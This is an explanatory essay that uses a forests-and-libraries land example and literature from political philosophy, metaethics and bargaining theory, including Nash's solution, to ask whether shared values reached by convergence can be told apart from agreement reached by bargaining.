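# Convergence of Values and Bargained Agreement: Can the Two Be Told Apart?

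## How two agents can reach the same outcome by different routes

Two routes, convergence and bargaining, can lead agents to act on the same values. In convergence, agents come to hold the same final values without any of them adjusting to the others in return for something. For example, two people who grow up on different continents may both come to think cruelty to animals is wrong. In bargaining, agents with different values settle on a joint course of action that each accepts because the others do their part, as when two parties in a coalition government vote for each other's bills. Political philosophers draw a closely related distinction between consensus and compromise, and writers on the far future distinguish convergence from bargaining when they ask how whole civilisations might come to pursue the same goals.

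### Forests and libraries

Two agents, A and B, each hold 10 units of land. A unit of A's land yields either 1 forest or 3 libraries. A unit of B's land yields either 3 forests or 1 library. Neither agent cares whose land a forest or library is on.

Suppose both agents value forests and libraries equally. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent wants, including how it weighs risks. Both agents here have the utility function F + L, where F is the total number of forests and L is the total number of libraries. Each unit of A's land can hold one forest or three libraries, so A builds 30 libraries. B's land has the opposite strengths, so B plants 30 forests. Neither needs to know that the other exists, because the best use of each agent's land doesn't depend on what the other does.

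Now suppose that A values only forests and B only libraries, so that A's utility is F and B's is L. Without a deal, A plants 10 forests on land much better suited to libraries, and B builds 10 libraries on land much better suited to forests. The disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they make no deal, is therefore 10 for A and 10 for B. Both can do better with a trade, the simplest kind of bargain, in which each does something the other values in exchange for something it values itself. A builds 30 libraries for B, B plants 30 forests for A, and each agent's utility rises from 10 to 30. The agents with shared values produced the same landscape, and each agent did the same work on the same plots.

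The utility functions describe each agent's attitude to risk as well as its ranking of landscapes. An agent with utility F is indifferent between 10 forests for certain and an even chance of 20 or none, while an agent whose utility is the square root of F would take the certain 10. The numbers do not compare satisfaction across agents, so A and B may not be equally pleased with the trade even though both have a utility of 30 after it.

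An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change can make one agent better off without making another worse off. The disagreement point is not efficient, because both agents prefer the trade. The trade is efficient. If A turned one unit of its land back to forest, for example, A would have 31 forests but B would have only 27 libraries. Other deals are also efficient. B might insist on keeping three of its units for libraries while A hands over its whole output, which would give 21 forests and 33 libraries. Both agents would still be far above 10. Two agents who valued forests and libraries equally would not choose this outcome, because it totals 54 and they could have 60. The bargained landscape therefore matches the one that shared values would produce only on certain terms of trade, and those terms depend partly on each side's bargaining power.

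| | Both value forests and libraries equally | A values forests, B values libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Utility functions | F + L for both | F for A, L for B |
| Result if each acts alone | 30 forests, 30 libraries | 10 forests, 10 libraries |
| Result of an even deal | no deal needed | 30 forests, 30 libraries |
| What A builds if B and its land disappear | 30 libraries | 10 forests |
| B's utility if B alone switches to libraries | falls from 60 to 40 | rises from 30 to 40 |

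The cases differ in the last two rows. If the agents are trading, A builds libraries only as long as it gets forests in return. B would also like to break the deal, since it could take A's 30 libraries, add 10 of its own and leave A with no forests. Trading agents therefore need a contract, reputation or mutual trust to maintain the arrangement, while agents with the same utility function do not.

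### Wanting a thing for itself and wanting it as a means

A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants only as a means to something else. Under the trade, A does want libraries, and it will buy stone for them and be annoyed when a roof leaks. But it wants them as a means of getting B's forests. An observer listing A's projects would include "libraries" whether A wanted them for their own sake or for the trade.

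Agreement about means is weak evidence that values have converged. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make this point in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity will reach a very good future, as part of a longer case against expecting moral convergence. People with very different worldviews now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Hedonists, who think that only pleasant experience makes a life go well, favour physical health, and so do people who think a life goes well when the person's preferences are satisfied. Both groups value health only as a means to something else. On this account, their agreement lasts as long as both are short of the same means. Once they have plenty and can shape lives more exactly, hedonists may work towards an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left in it, which the other group has no reason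 to want. The essay also gives the example of two book buyers, one who wants as many books as possible and one who finds it useful to be well-read. The first ends up with far more books, including some she will never open.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) says that if values converge completely, people will pursue them "without any need for trade", and if values diverge completely, there is no common goal to fund. It focuses mainly on the cases in between, where people have some values in common and some of their own. Suppose a million people each control a galaxy, and each cares a thousand times more about simulations of themselves than about a good that everybody values a little. Acting alone, each person uses their whole galaxy for simulations. If they all agree to fund the common good instead, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth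 as much, which is a thousandfold gain. These people share a final value but still need an agreement to act on it.

The forests and libraries example also shows the reverse possibility. Suppose A values a library at a fraction w of a forest, and B values a forest at the same fraction w of a library. A unit of A's land is then worth 1 to A as forest and 3w as libraries. If w is one fifth, A plants forests unless the two make a deal, which raises the total value to each agent from 12 to 36. If w is one half, the libraries on a unit of A's land are worth 1.5 to A, so A builds them without a deal, and B plants forests for the same reason. The result is again 30 of each, though the agents have made no bargain and their values have not converged, since each still values its own favourite twice as highly. When land is this lopsided, sufficient overlap in values can therefore produce the same landscape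 as convergence or bargaining.

### Where writers draw the line

Political philosophers have distinguished the two most explicitly, for agents who start out in dispute. Friderike Spang (2017), in *Dealing with Disagreement*, warns that people easily confuse consensus with compromise because both settle a disagreement. A consensus requires the parties to change their minds about the issue, whereas in a compromise they keep their opposing views and give up part of what they claim. She quotes the philosopher Daniel Weinstock: "it does not count as a compromise when you change your mind". The content of a settlement need not show which of the two it is. Suppose each party holds three principles, only one of which they share, and they base an agreement on that one alone. On Spang's account, the agreement is a compromise if each party sacrificed its other principles to reach it, and what the philosopher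 John Rawls called an overlapping consensus if the parties endorse it without sacrifice, each for its own reasons.

Véronique Zanetti (2011), in *Justice, Peace and Compromise*, distinguishes compromise from consensus by how each is reached and what sustains it. Parties negotiate a compromise but not a consensus, which rests on a conviction they have come to share. Each party supports a compromise only as long as the other holds its rival position. This condition is slightly different from the one in the table. A stops building libraries if B stops delivering forests, but A would also stop if B no longer valued libraries. If B came to value only forests, the two would have converged, and they would use all the land for 40 forests.

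These accounts concern citizens or parties who meet and argue. Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a draft written as an outline, applies a similar division to agents who may never meet. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might include galactic civilisations, the operators of a simulation in which humans live, superintelligent machines or a god. Its members might be at war, ignore one another or act as one, and Bostrom names two possible sources of a high degree of cohesion.

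Bostrom calls one of these routes "ontogenetic convergence", in which agents end up with the same or mostly compatible preferences because common factors shape their development. Sufficiently enlightened minds might always, or nearly always, arrive at one set of preferences. Societies with advanced technology, including AI advisers and reliable means of redesigning themselves, might also drift towards shared values or norms. The shared values may not be good ones, since Bostrom also thinks it possible that AI systems whose makers fail to give them the intended goals nearly all end up with similar unintended goals.

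The alternative is coordination among members who "come to the table with divergent preferences and practices". Members who interact physically could develop norms much as people do, and those who cannot might still model one another's choices and base their own on what they expect the others to do. Bostrom explains elsewhere in the draft how this modelling could create cohesion among members with different final values. One member may want a third party to behave a certain way only because it believes that a second member is modelling that behaviour and will respond to it in a matter the first cares about. This preference is instrumental, like A's preference for libraries. Bostrom does not estimate which source of cohesion is more likely.

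In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two ways in which humanity might arrive at a future that captures most of the value it could have. In the first, most people with power come to an accurate view of what is good and are moved to promote it. In the second, only some do, and they reach the goal through "trade or compromise" with everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the second is the more realistic hope. The trades they describe have the same form as the one between A and B. Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering, so Bob starts to recycle and Annie stops dropping litter. Their notion of convergence is narrower than the one used for A and B, because it requires people to converge on the correct moral view. In the broader sense, two agents who both came to value only forests would have converged, whether or not forests are what matters. The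 second way also combines convergence with trade, since some people must come to the correct view before they can trade to promote what is good.

### Three questions

Asking whether convergence can be told apart from bargaining raises three questions: whether the concepts differ, whether an observer could find out which route two agents took, and whether anything depends on the difference. The answers can differ, since two concepts may be distinct even when nobody can tell which of them fits a given case.

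The two versions of the example are easy to distinguish conceptually, because they differ in the agents' utility functions and in what each agent would do without the other. Cases that mix convergence and bargaining are harder. Zanetti considers the objection that parties who compromise for moral reasons already agree that social peace is worth more than getting their way. She grants that they share this minimal conviction but holds that the result is still a compromise, since they continue to disagree about the issue itself and regret what they gave up. Bostrom describes a similar case in which two countries at war both wish that an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting would step in. They agree on a norm but on very little else. In such cases it seems best to ask about each value separately, since the countries may have converged on wanting an arbitrator but would still have to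 bargain over the border.

An observer who sees only the finished landscape cannot tell which route the agents took, since an even trade and shared values both produce 30 forests and 30 libraries. A split of 21 and 33 would count against shared values of the kind in the example, and so would a sudden change in what A builds after B leaves. Zanetti wants to classify settlements partly by the motives behind them, but concedes that there is no empirical way to identify the quality of those motives.

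Whether the route matters depends on the question being asked. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks whether competition will push the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He counts a future as chosen if the dominant actors could have agreed to it in a bargain, even if the compromise leaves none of them fully satisfied. The two landscapes are equivalent by that test. But he treats the routes to a chosen future separately, because different things can go wrong on each. Actors with different preferences may fail to reach a deal because they have different information about the strength of their positions, or because they cannot commit to keeping it. Actors with a common goal face no collective action problem in the strict sense, although they may still have trouble sharing information or overseeing joint work.

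The route may also affect how long an agreement lasts. Zanetti reports that Rawls distrusted a modus vivendi, his term for an arrangement that the parties keep only out of interest and will drop as soon as they think they can do better. B fits this description if it is trading, since it would get 40 libraries if it could get away with cheating. The route may affect how much respect a shared norm deserves from outsiders, too. Bostrom suggests that, on some views of ethics, humans have reason to defer to the moral opinions of the cosmic host because its members are likely to be better judges. That reason is strongest if the members reached the same opinion separately. If they still disagree and accept the norm only to keep the peace, it may reflect what each could offer or withhold more than what is right.

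## Convergence: what it takes to arrive at the same values independently

Agents can converge on the same values through several different processes. Two people might each reason their way to a moral truth, or reason from similar starting points to similar conclusions. A shared upbringing might give them both a value before they have thought about it. Or people with other values might die out or lose influence, so that everyone who remains agrees. One could say that the agents arrived at the value independently in all these cases, but "independently" would mean something different in each.

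### Processes that lead to shared values

Suppose there are moral truths and careful thought can find them. A and B might then both conclude that forests and libraries matter equally, much as mathematicians in different countries might prove the same theorem. Each would have reached that conclusion even if the other had never existed. Their conclusions would also depend little on their own histories, because good enough reasoning would correct for a bad start.

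Agents might also agree after reflection because they started with similar intuitions. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill separate these possibilities by asking who would agree in the right conditions. If humans, aliens and AI systems would all reach the same ethical views, the starting point matters little. If humans would agree with each other but not with aliens, their agreement comes partly from what they had in common before they began reflecting. Each person still reasons independently, but would have reached different views from different starting intuitions.

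A shared starting point may not keep people together for long. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people today to walkers who have gone 10 metres from the same spot and so must still be near each other. If two walkers' headings differ by ten degrees, for example, they are less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres and more than 17 miles apart after 100 miles. The essay also describes reflection as at least partly a random walk. People would then separate more slowly, because the typical distance between two random walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps, but a hundred times as much reflection would still leave them about ten times as far apart.

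Two value systems that change independently stop moving apart if something pulls both towards the same values. A moral truth could do this if people can perceive it. The drift towards shared values that Bostrom considers possible among advanced societies could do it too. He thinks the limited convergence so far is only weak evidence against this drift, because material and technological conditions are likely to change so much.

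A common cause can produce agreement without any reflection. Siblings may both love forests because their parents took them walking every weekend, and two AI systems may pursue the same goal because their developers trained them the same way. Neither copied the other, but a different childhood or training process would have changed the values of both.

Selection can produce agreement without anyone changing their mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that people with impartial, altruistic values save more than people who discount the future, and perhaps have more children. If the savers start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 1%, they would own half after about 234 years and 99% after about 470. The savers may have acquired their values separately and for unrelated reasons, and they dominate because the same selection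 pressure acted on everyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this pressure would favour good values, since a person can save just as patiently for a misguided ideology or for her own distant future. Selection may also be too slow to matter if people make the most important decisions soon and the results last.

### Independence and common causes

Two agents can be statistically dependent without influencing each other, meaning that an observer can learn something about one agent's values from the other's. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach explained how with his common-cause principle. He argued in *The Direction of Time* (1956) that if two events occur together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause.

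Two agents, A and B, are statistically independent in holding a value if the probability that both hold it equals the product of the probabilities that each does. Suppose A and B grow up at opposite ends of one region and never meet. Half of all regions use a school curriculum that praises forests and libraries alike. Pupils who follow this curriculum come to value forests and libraries equally with probability 0.9, and other pupils do so with probability 0.1. For an observer who doesn't know which curriculum the region uses, each agent has a probability of 0.5 of holding this value. If the agents were statistically independent, both would hold it with probability 0.25, but the actual probability is 0.41, the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1. Learning that A holds the value should therefore raise the observer's probability that B does from 0.5 to 0.82.

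The correlation disappears for an observer who knows the curriculum. If the region uses the curriculum that praises both, B holds the value with probability 0.9 whatever A thinks. In Reichenbach's terms, the common cause *c* "screens off" the two events from each other: P(*a* and *b* | *c*) = P(*a* | *c*) × P(*b* | *c*), and the same equation holds when *c* is absent.

The principle has exceptions. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain are correlated because both have risen over the centuries, though they share no relevant cause. Two isolated societies could likewise both become more tolerant century by century, each for its own reasons.

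Moral truth doesn't fit the principle neatly either. Many realists, who believe that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, also believe that these truths are necessary and don't cause anything. A necessary truth is not an event that might have failed to occur. But for an observer who doesn't know the moral truth, A's and B's conclusions can still be correlated, because A's careful conclusion is a clue to the truth and therefore to what B will conclude. A perfect selective filter leaves no correlation to explain, because an observer who knows that only agents with a certain value survive can predict B's value without knowing A's.

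Convergence requires neither causal nor statistical independence. A might give B an argument that changes B's mind, and they would then share a value because A influenced B. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about ideas so potent that considering one makes a person likely to adopt it. If such an idea spread through a population, its members would lack both kinds of independence, but none of them would have adopted the idea in return for anything. The definition excludes only influence that works through the prospect of a response, as when B offers to plant forests if A takes up libraries.

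### Why agreement about means can end

Convergence also has to concern final values, so shared support for health and wealth is weak evidence of it. Suppose A values only forests and B values only libraries, and their land floods every spring until someone builds a dyke. Both agents would make the dyke their first priority, but they would disagree about how to use every acre of the land once it was dry.

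Moorhouse and MacAskill show how such agreement could run out by imagining people with different ultimate values who list the improvements they want in order of priority. Curing easily curable diseases comes first on every list, and ending extreme poverty comes next. Eventually the lists have no more items in common. After that, the steps that lead to a nearly ideal future on one view may rule out a nearly ideal future on another.

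Disagreement can mislead an observer too. Two people who share all their final values may still disagree about whether to legalise euthanasia because they expect different consequences from it. Better information would end their dispute, whereas better information about the land would only show A and B more precisely what each of them should do with it.

### The argument that ideal reflection would lead to agreement

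The most developed argument for convergence on final values comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) starts from the idea that moral reasons apply to people whatever they want. If cruelty is wrong, a person has a reason to avoid it even if they enjoy it. To explain such reasons without positing mysterious moral properties, Smith proposed that something is desirable if people would want it for its own sake once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Such people would know all the relevant facts, make no mistakes about means and ends, have vividly imagined the alternatives, and have a coherent and unified set of desires.

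These requirements don't yet make reasons independent of what people happen to want. One person's desires could centre on forests and another's on libraries, and both sets could be perfectly coherent. Smith therefore added convergence as a further requirement. On his view, a thing is desirable only if everyone whose desires survived the criticism would want it. "Everyone" includes all possible rational beings, because agreement among existing people could be an accident. Even if every actual person wanted only pleasure, the inhabitants of another possible world could all want something else.

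Smith expected this agreement to occur because of the way moral argument works. When people change their beliefs about what is desirable, coherence requires their desires to change as well. Moral argument tends to bring people to agree, and people have resolved disputes that once seemed as deadlocked as today's. Smith thought the best explanation was that they were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but can be known by reflection.

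In *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* (2011), Derek Parfit defends a similar claim about beliefs. He thinks nearly everyone would hold sufficiently similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. The claim is interesting only if one can identify a distorting influence without first deciding which beliefs are false. Otherwise anyone who still disagreed would count as having distorted beliefs, and the claim would be true by definition.

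Parfit also tries to show that three rival traditions agree more than their members think. Kantians favour principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, rule consequentialists favour principles whose general acceptance would make things go best, and contractualists favour principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit argues that the best versions of these theories lead to the same principles, and compares their supporters to people climbing one mountain from different sides. His argument relies on the contested premise that a person's reasons to favour themselves or their family never outweigh impartial reasons. Even if it succeeds, it establishes agreement only about which acts are wrong. A Kantian and a consequentialist could agree about every case and still value different things for their own sake.

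In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) asks what Smith's rational agents are supposed to agree on. Two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves have the same desire in one sense and conflicting desires in another. Smith has the first sense in mind, so agents who all cared only about their own pleasure would count as having converged, even though they would not share a utility function. Sobel also points out that agreement can be more or less specific. It would be surprising if all rational agents wanted to hear the same album at high volume, but not if they all wanted to live a good life. If a defender of convergence can always move to a vaguer description when a disagreement appears, nothing could refute the claim.

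Tastes pose a further problem, since nobody expects reason to settle whether people should like beer or wine. Smith counts a person's tastes among their circumstances. Someone who prefers beer can agree that, if they preferred wine, they would have a reason to go to the wine bar. As Sobel notes, this works only for preferences that people treat as tastes. Someone who opposes cruelty doesn't think cruelty would be fine if they came to enjoy it. All rational agents would therefore have to agree on their ideals and on which preferences are ideals. If A and B treated their love of forests and libraries as tastes, they could both accept the rule "build what you like" and so converge in Smith's sense. But A's utility would still be F and B's would still be L, so they would still need a trade.

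Sobel is equally sceptical about the evidence from history. Many of the moral arguments that produced agreement in the past contained factual and logical errors. Often their audiences were in no position to object, or already shared the speaker's moral vocabulary and education. Smith needs cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because the arguments were good. Parfit's optimism, which Smith shares, makes such cases harder to find. Parfit thought that belief in God had prevented moral reasoning from developing freely, and hoped that secular ethics, still very young, might eventually reach agreement. But if religion did hold moral reasoning back, agreements that people reached on religious grounds are weak evidence of what free reasoning would achieve.

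The convergence on liberal values over the past few centuries is open to the same doubt. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three explanations of it that don't involve moral insight. Liberal values may have spread in a single historical wave, and different values could easily have spread instead if, say, China had industrialised first. Liberal values may also suit industrial economies, so that societies holding them did better than others. Or global trade and the fear of war may have given people a reason to conform. The first explanation appeals to a common cause and the second to selection. The third would not be convergence, at least for people who conformed to gain something from others.

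In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith concedes that the argument for convergence he made thirty years earlier in *The Moral Problem* failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modelled on the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises, finds grounds to reject them and ends up with a coherent set of beliefs and desires. To show that one of them has reasoned badly, Smith would have to identify which premises deserve belief. He cannot choose the premises that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because convergence was supposed to establish that there is such a truth. In *The Moral Problem* he blamed lasting disagreement on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now accepts that he never defined those faults without assuming the answer.

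Smith now defends a narrower convergence based on what it takes to be an ideal agent, one that reliably does what it has most reason to do. An agent's plans are fragile if its later self or other agents may frustrate them. So in a world of ideal agents, all would want everyone to have the capacity to learn about the world and act on their desires, and none would want to interfere with anyone's use of that capacity. Beyond this, Smith accepts that agents may want different things. He admits that the shared desires are vague and that people would still need to agree on social rules to make them precise. On this view, A and B would converge on not burning down each other's work, even if one still loved forests and the other libraries.

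Smith's opponents may not accept even this much. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that his earlier theory had no adequate answer to Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal. Since that theory required unanimity, a single fully rational criminal with no wish to reform would refute it. The narrower theory counts the criminal as less than ideal because he lacks the desire not to interfere, but he may reply that he never wanted to be ideal in that sense.

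### The case against widespread moral convergence

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against the narrower kind of convergence they consider, which is convergence on the correct moral view. They call it widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, and it requires most people with power to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor doesn't qualify if they would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better. The argument is a dilemma, with one set of premises that applies if moral realism is true and another that applies if it is false.

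If realism is true, the essay claims, the correct morality will probably strike most people as weird or even alien, because nothing ties it to what they already want. The best reply is that it need not seem alien to the people who eventually accept it. The essay compares persuading people of such a morality to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest would have been baffled, but many of his distant successors care about privacy, and the change happened gradually. Smith's recent theory offers another reply. If moral truths follow from what it takes to be an ideal agent, they amount to the familiar advice to help people and leave them alone. Neither reply is decisive, because gradual change can lead people away from the truth as easily as towards it, and Smith's principles are too vague to determine which of many possible futures would be best.

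The next premise is that people may not be moved by the moral truth even if they could discover it. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate by their nature. If they do, people have a reason to avoid learning truths that would turn them against their own interests, as some people avoid lectures about charity. If they don't, people can accept the truth without changing how they act. One reply is that avoidance is difficult, since a person has to guess an argument's conclusion before deciding not to hear it. Smith would add that people who come to believe the truth are incoherent if they don't want what they believe to be desirable, and that an ideally rational person would correct this. Moorhouse and MacAskill could accept this and still doubt that many people want to be ideally rational. They suspect that most people would either see no sense in reflecting on the good or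 regard their own idealised selves as strangers.

A stronger reply is that a very weak moral motive might be enough once people are rich. Suppose a person's utility is ln(*c*) + 0.001*g*, where *c* is what they spend on themselves and *g* is what they spend on doing good. Each extra unit of *c* adds less than the one before, while each unit of *g* always adds 0.001. The person therefore spends the first 1,000 units on themselves and everything after that on doing good. With an income of 1,000 they would spend nothing on doing good, but with an income of a million they would spend 99.9% of it that way.

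This result depends on the shape of the selfish term. With *c* in place of ln(*c*), the same person spends everything on themselves at any income. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such preferences are quite possible, since people might want ever more copies of themselves, galaxies to collect, or larger art installations than a rival's. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is only weak evidence against the optimistic version, because some billionaires may be saving to give later.

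If realism is false, there is no mind-independent truth for anyone to find. The essay focuses on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on people's own attitudes. On the simplest version, accurate convergence would require the rest of society to adopt one's present preferences, which cannot happen for everyone because those preferences conflict. A subjectivist can avoid this by appealing to what people would want after ideal reflection. But then people need to agree on what counts as ideal reflection, and a subjectivist has no objective standard to offer someone who prefers a different method. People may differ in how much weight they give their first intuitions, how much they care about simplicity, and how far they will let reflection change them. According to the essay, some rules, such as avoiding contradictions and factual errors, appeal to almost everyone but are far too weak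 to produce full agreement.

The last premise is that ethics has too many free parameters, which are questions that nothing forces people to answer the same way. Even two people who converge on classical utilitarianism, and so want as much pleasure as possible, still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. The range of possible experiences is enormous and includes kinds that nobody has ever had. Shared human preferences evolved to deal with a tiny part of that range and give little guidance about the rest. People who aren't classical utilitarians have further questions to settle, including how to trade one good off against another.

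The best reply is that people may only need to agree approximately. Suppose A values forests and libraries equally, while B counts a library as worth *w* forests. B's land yields three forests or one library per unit, so B plants forests as long as *w* is below 3, as A would. If *w* is 4, B builds 10 libraries instead, and A's utility falls from 60 to 40. How much disagreement people can tolerate depends on their options. If B's land could produce three of either, the slightest difference in *w* would change everything B built. But this need not hurt A, because at a *w* of 1.01, B would build 30 libraries, which A values exactly as much as 30 forests.

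The premise therefore depends on a further assumption, that value falls off steeply as people miss the target. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend this assumption in an earlier essay, arguing that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value available. If they are right, small disagreements about which experiences matter could lose as much value as large disagreements about forests and libraries. People might still agree on some of the parameters through a common cause, such as taking moral advice from the same AI system. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to choose advisers with different training and personalities, though how different such systems will be is an empirical question. Convergence that came only from a shared adviser would give people no assurance that they were right.

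The dilemma is thus a stronger objection to complete agreement than to convergence on particular values. For example, it gives little reason to doubt that many kinds of agent could come to oppose pointless suffering, even if they never agreed on the best use of a galaxy.

### A definition of convergence

Two or more agents have converged on a value if they meet three conditions:

1. Each of them holds it as a final value.
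2. It ranks the same outcomes in the same way for all of them. "Forests on my own land" is therefore a different value for A and for B.
3. None of them adopted it because of how others would respond.

Convergence doesn't require the agents to be right, to have reflected, to have been out of contact with each other or to agree about everything else.

The last condition is the hardest to apply because it concerns the past. Suppose A began building libraries years ago in exchange for forests from B, and has since grown so fond of libraries that it would keep building them if B disappeared. A now holds the same final value as B, and its present motives don't show why it first adopted that value. By the definition they have not converged, since A adopted the value for what B would do in return. The same applies to people who adopt a belief under social pressure and later come to hold it sincerely.

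Motives may also be mixed. A might already have been starting to value libraries when B made its offer. The natural test is whether A would have adopted the value if it had expected no response from anyone, but A may not know the answer. A might also come to value libraries because it wrongly expects B to reward it with forests. In that case A made no bargain, because B took no part, but A did not converge with B either.

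## Bargaining and trade between agents with different values

A bargain needs at least two parties, each acting partly because of what the other will do. The trade between A and B meets four conditions: the agents have different values, there is a disagreement point, each side gains from the deal, and each does its part only if the other does. Some of these conditions are less strict than they seem.

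### What a bargain needs

Agents with the same utility function have nothing to bargain over, because an outcome that is best for one is best for the other. They can still exchange things. Suppose two charities exist only to cure malaria. One has a spare car and needs a web designer, and the other has a spare web designer and needs a car. Each would give the other what it needs even if it got nothing back. If the charities had different aims, each would rather have both the car and the designer, so they would have to bargain over the exchange. Even so, *Modeling Bargaining* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) describes bargainers as sharing an interest in reaching some agreement while differing over which one.

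Different beliefs can also lead agents to bargain. A and B might both have the utility function F + L but disagree about whether a disease is about to kill the trees. They could then haggle over how much land to plant, but their dispute would be about facts rather than values.

Every bargain has a disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree, although nobody may know exactly what it is. If the alternative is a fight, the disagreement point is a gamble. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists competing for control of the future. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, even with all the suffering they contain, while the welfarists would give up most habitats to end that suffering. Each side has an even chance of winning, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each. They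 might instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists care about least. If each side values this compromise at 60, both prefer it to the fight.

The disagreement point also distinguishes a bargain from a decision by one person who is unsure between two views. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) notes that someone who is unsure which of two moral views is correct faces much the same problem as two people who hold one view each. The uncertain person and the pair both want to avoid options that are worse according to both views. But a single uncertain person has no equivalent of a failure to agree.

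Each party must also expect to gain, or it would refuse the deal, though the gain may not arrive. Ord describes two people who plan to spend a Sunday working separately on their own moral projects. They would achieve more together, but each thinks the other's project is not quite important enough to join. Suppose each values working alone at 10, teaming up on their own project at 20 and teaming up on the other's at 9. Tossing a coin to choose a shared project then has an expected value of 14.5 for each, but whoever loses the toss gets only 9, less than from working alone. They could also alternate from week to week, or the winner could redirect some donations to the loser's favourite charity.

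Some agents would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik imagines one that values a quantity of matter M at M², because it thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size. Half the matter is worth M²/4 to it, while an even chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2. Two such agents would rather fight than divide the matter equally. They could do better still by tossing a coin for all of it, which would give them the same chances without the losses of a fight.

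The last condition distinguishes a bargain from a coincidence. If A would have built 30 libraries anyway, B's forests are a gift, even if B thinks it is trading for the libraries. But the parties don't have to act at the same time. If A builds first, B's forests can no longer affect what A does, but B may still plant them because A has built. B is also most tempted to cheat at this point, because it already has everything it wanted from A.

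### Bargaining without talking

Parties can bargain without exchanging words. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) covers tacit as well as explicit bargaining. Adversaries bargain tacitly when they watch and interpret each other's behaviour, each knowing that the other is doing the same. Schelling developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where one example is the Second World War, in which armies held poison gas but did not use it against each other. He regarded this as a largely tacit agreement. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussion, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances.

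A and B could reach their deal in the same way. A builds three libraries on one plot and waits. B notices, plants three forests on a plot of its own, and waits in turn. If either stops, the other stops too. After ten rounds they have 30 libraries and 30 forests without either having made an offer or a promise.

Tacit bargainers may have to settle for terms that are easy to recognise. In one of Schelling's informal experiments, two players who could not communicate each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, one player won $3 and the other $2. If both chose tails, the prizes were reversed, and if they chose differently, they won nothing. Of the 22 players who stood to gain more from heads, 16 chose it, but so did 15 of the 22 who stood to gain more from tails. Those 15 apparently gave way just because heads comes first in the phrase "heads or tails".

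### Nash's solution

A and B have many efficient deals to choose from, and something has to determine which one they make. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then asked what any reasonable solution would have to satisfy, and arrived at four requirements:

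- The parties don't choose a deal if another would be better for both.
- The solution doesn't depend on the scale of either utility function, since the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary.
- If the situation is the same for both parties, they gain equally.
- If some deals that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, they choose the same deal as before.

Only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the feasible outcome that maximises

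(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u is what each agent gets from the deal and d is what it gets at the disagreement point. Both gains must be positive.

To prove this, we measure each agent's gain from the disagreement point and choose units so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each agent exactly 1. No feasible deal can then have gains totaling more than 2. If one did, the agents could use a lottery to mix a small chance of it with the deal at (1, 1), and the product of their expected gains would exceed 1. Next, we enlarge the set of deals to a symmetrical one in which gains still never total more than 2. Efficiency and symmetry together require the agents to choose (1, 1) from this larger set. The original set also contains (1, 1) and lacks only deals that the agents would not have chosen, so they must choose (1, 1) there too.

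Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that Nash's efficiency requirement can be replaced by individual rationality, the requirement that each party gain from the deal, without changing the solution. Anyone who accepts Nash's other requirements and expects both sides to gain is therefore already committed to an efficient deal.

Nash illustrated the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. With the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. Bill trades the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because if he kept it the gains would be 14 and 4, with a product of 56. The values don't show that Bill would miss the ball more than Jack would enjoy it, because Nash set the two scales separately.

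In the forests and libraries example, the even trade gives A and B a gain of 20 each, for a product of 400. The deal in which B keeps three units for libraries gives gains of 11 and 23, for a product of 253. Nash's solution is therefore 30 forests and 30 libraries, which is also what agents who valued both equally would build.

### When B has more land

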